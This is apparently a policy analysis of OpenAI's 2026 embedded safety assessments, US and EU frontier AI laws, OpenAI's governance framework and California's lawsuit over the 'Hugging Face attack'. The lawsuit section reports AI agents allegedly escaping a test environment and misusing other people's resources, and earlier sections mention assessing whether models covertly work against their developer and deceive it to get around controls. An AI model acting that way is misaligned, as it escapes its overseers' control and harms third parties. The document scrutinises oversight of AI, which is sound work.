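Three weeks of access produced findings that months of ordinary outside testing might have missed. Under access terms like these, a developer can also easily keep most of the evidence private.

In September, Altman promised outside assessors "employee-like access". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI then published four areas for assessment and seven principles, including time to fix problems before assessors publish them. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table uses terms that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

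| Assessor | What it will examine | Planned length | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports, subject to redaction of confidential information |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by studying the numbers inside the model | Not stated | Lessons and findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
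| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Not stated | Not stated in the quoted terms |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Findings, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI |

METR may also carry out a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors, if the two agree on its scope.

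Apollo's terms are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which gives OpenAI a reason not to decline too often.

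The assessors' access is still much narrower than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint about management might reasonably stay quiet.

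OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to work more closely with the assessors. Protecting trade secrets is also legitimate, since some of these organizations work with its competitors. But none of this requires OpenAI to give up on the September promise, which Altman made without these limits.

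Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams and the staff they may speak to. The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI. Financial ties could also affect independence. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. That work may still make training safer, but it isn't much of an audit.

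Lack of time also limits what outside assessors can learn. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site in total. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. An assessor with moderate access for six months may learn more than one with full access for a week.

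GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper published in September, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate serious findings. It recommends that they cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security, and model alignment. OpenAI's first phase covers alignment fairly well, but it covers the monitors less and the security of internal agents very little. Its engagements are also temporary.

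As thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the most serious omission for the safety baselines. An assessor could check, for instance, whether OpenAI kept its stopping rule with Astra, without judging any hard scientific question. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. An assessor who could show that OpenAI had broken a rule would be harder to ignore.

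OpenAI has linked the assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent checks of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord is voluntary too, so an assessor who finds that OpenAI has broken a promise can publish the finding but can't make OpenAI stop.

### What the law requires

The law can require a developer to publish its safety rules and follow them, or it can require a certain level of safety. Most of the new American duties are of the first kind. European law comes closer to the second, although it leaves developers a lot of room to define acceptable risk.

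California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards, secure unreleased weights and manage the risks of internal use. The act doesn't set a security level, a minimum resistance to jailbreaks or a point at which training must stop.

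The same conduct could therefore be legal for a developer with a weak framework and illegal for one with a strong framework, which gives companies some reason to write vague promises. But a company that publishes a specific rule faces legal risk if it ignores that rule, and it must explain any material change within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this ban. The ban would have required developers to reach a level of safety, even if courts had to work out what "unreasonable" meant.

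The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for their models. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives more detail. Signatories agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. They set the criteria for this themselves, but the European Commission can question their conclusions and impose fines.

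| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset protection | Publish and follow practices for securing unreleased weights | Similar | "Adequate" cybersecurity; under the Code, a security goal that names the attackers |
| Restricting deployment | Publish and follow a process for assessing risks; report on each new model | Similar, without the proposed ban on unreasonable risk | Mitigate systemic risks; under the Code, release only if they are acceptable |
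| Restricting development | Publish and follow rules for risks from internal use | Similar | Under the Code, continue development only if risks are acceptable |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Timing | In force since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

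For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum penalty would be $600 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. Delaying a large training run by a week could easily cost a developer more than $1 million, so the Californian penalty alone is unlikely to persuade a developer to delay. Bad publicity and the risk of other lawsuits may matter more.

California also requires reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but it defines them narrowly. Loss of control or theft of weights counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. The Hugging Face attack may not meet this definition, although a regulator would want to hear about it.

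### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is its official framework under the Californian act and the public summary of its safety framework under the European Code. It covers some risks that the Preparedness Framework doesn't track, including harmful manipulation and loss of control. It sorts models into three tiers, and the top tier for cybersecurity has almost the same definition as Critical.

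The legal framework is slightly firmer on asset protection than the older document. It lists approval by several people among the protections for unreleased weights, while the older document says only that this "may" be one of them. The European Code requires OpenAI to name the attackers it plans to stop. The public version of the framework doesn't name them, but OpenAI may do so in the full version that goes to the Commission's AI Office.

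OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk. It also writes down why it considers the risk acceptable and what might make that conclusion wrong. This is good practice because it gives the company a list of events that should prompt a new review.

The two documents differ most on restricting development. The legal framework's sections on risk tiers and safeguards have no equivalent of the Preparedness Framework's halt for Critical models. They allow continued development and internal use when OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable. The legal framework as a whole applies to internal models only in some cases.

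California requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under the act, and OpenAI has designated the legal framework for that purpose. The halt on Critical models is in the Preparedness Framework, a separate, voluntary document. To enforce the halt in court, a regulator would first have to show that the act covers promises made in that document, so OpenAI's strictest rule may be the hardest to enforce. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework exists partly to go beyond the law, which is a fair reason to keep two documents.

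### California's lawsuit

Older laws may fill part of this gap. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance in its caption. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control.

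The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. If the state can prove this, OpenAI will find it harder to present the attack as a surprise. ITPro reports that Bonta also said the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) says the suit accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations.

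The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also pointed to its technical reports and stronger safeguards. These points may be relevant to what a court should order now, but they don't rebut the allegation that the safeguards were inadequate in July.

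Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he alleges. Those profits could far exceed the $1 million penalty in the frontier AI act. The order could also set conditions for testing and training, such as monitoring every agent that can run code. OpenAI's leadership can waive the company's own rules, but it could not waive those conditions or use a competitor's carelessness as an excuse for breaking them.
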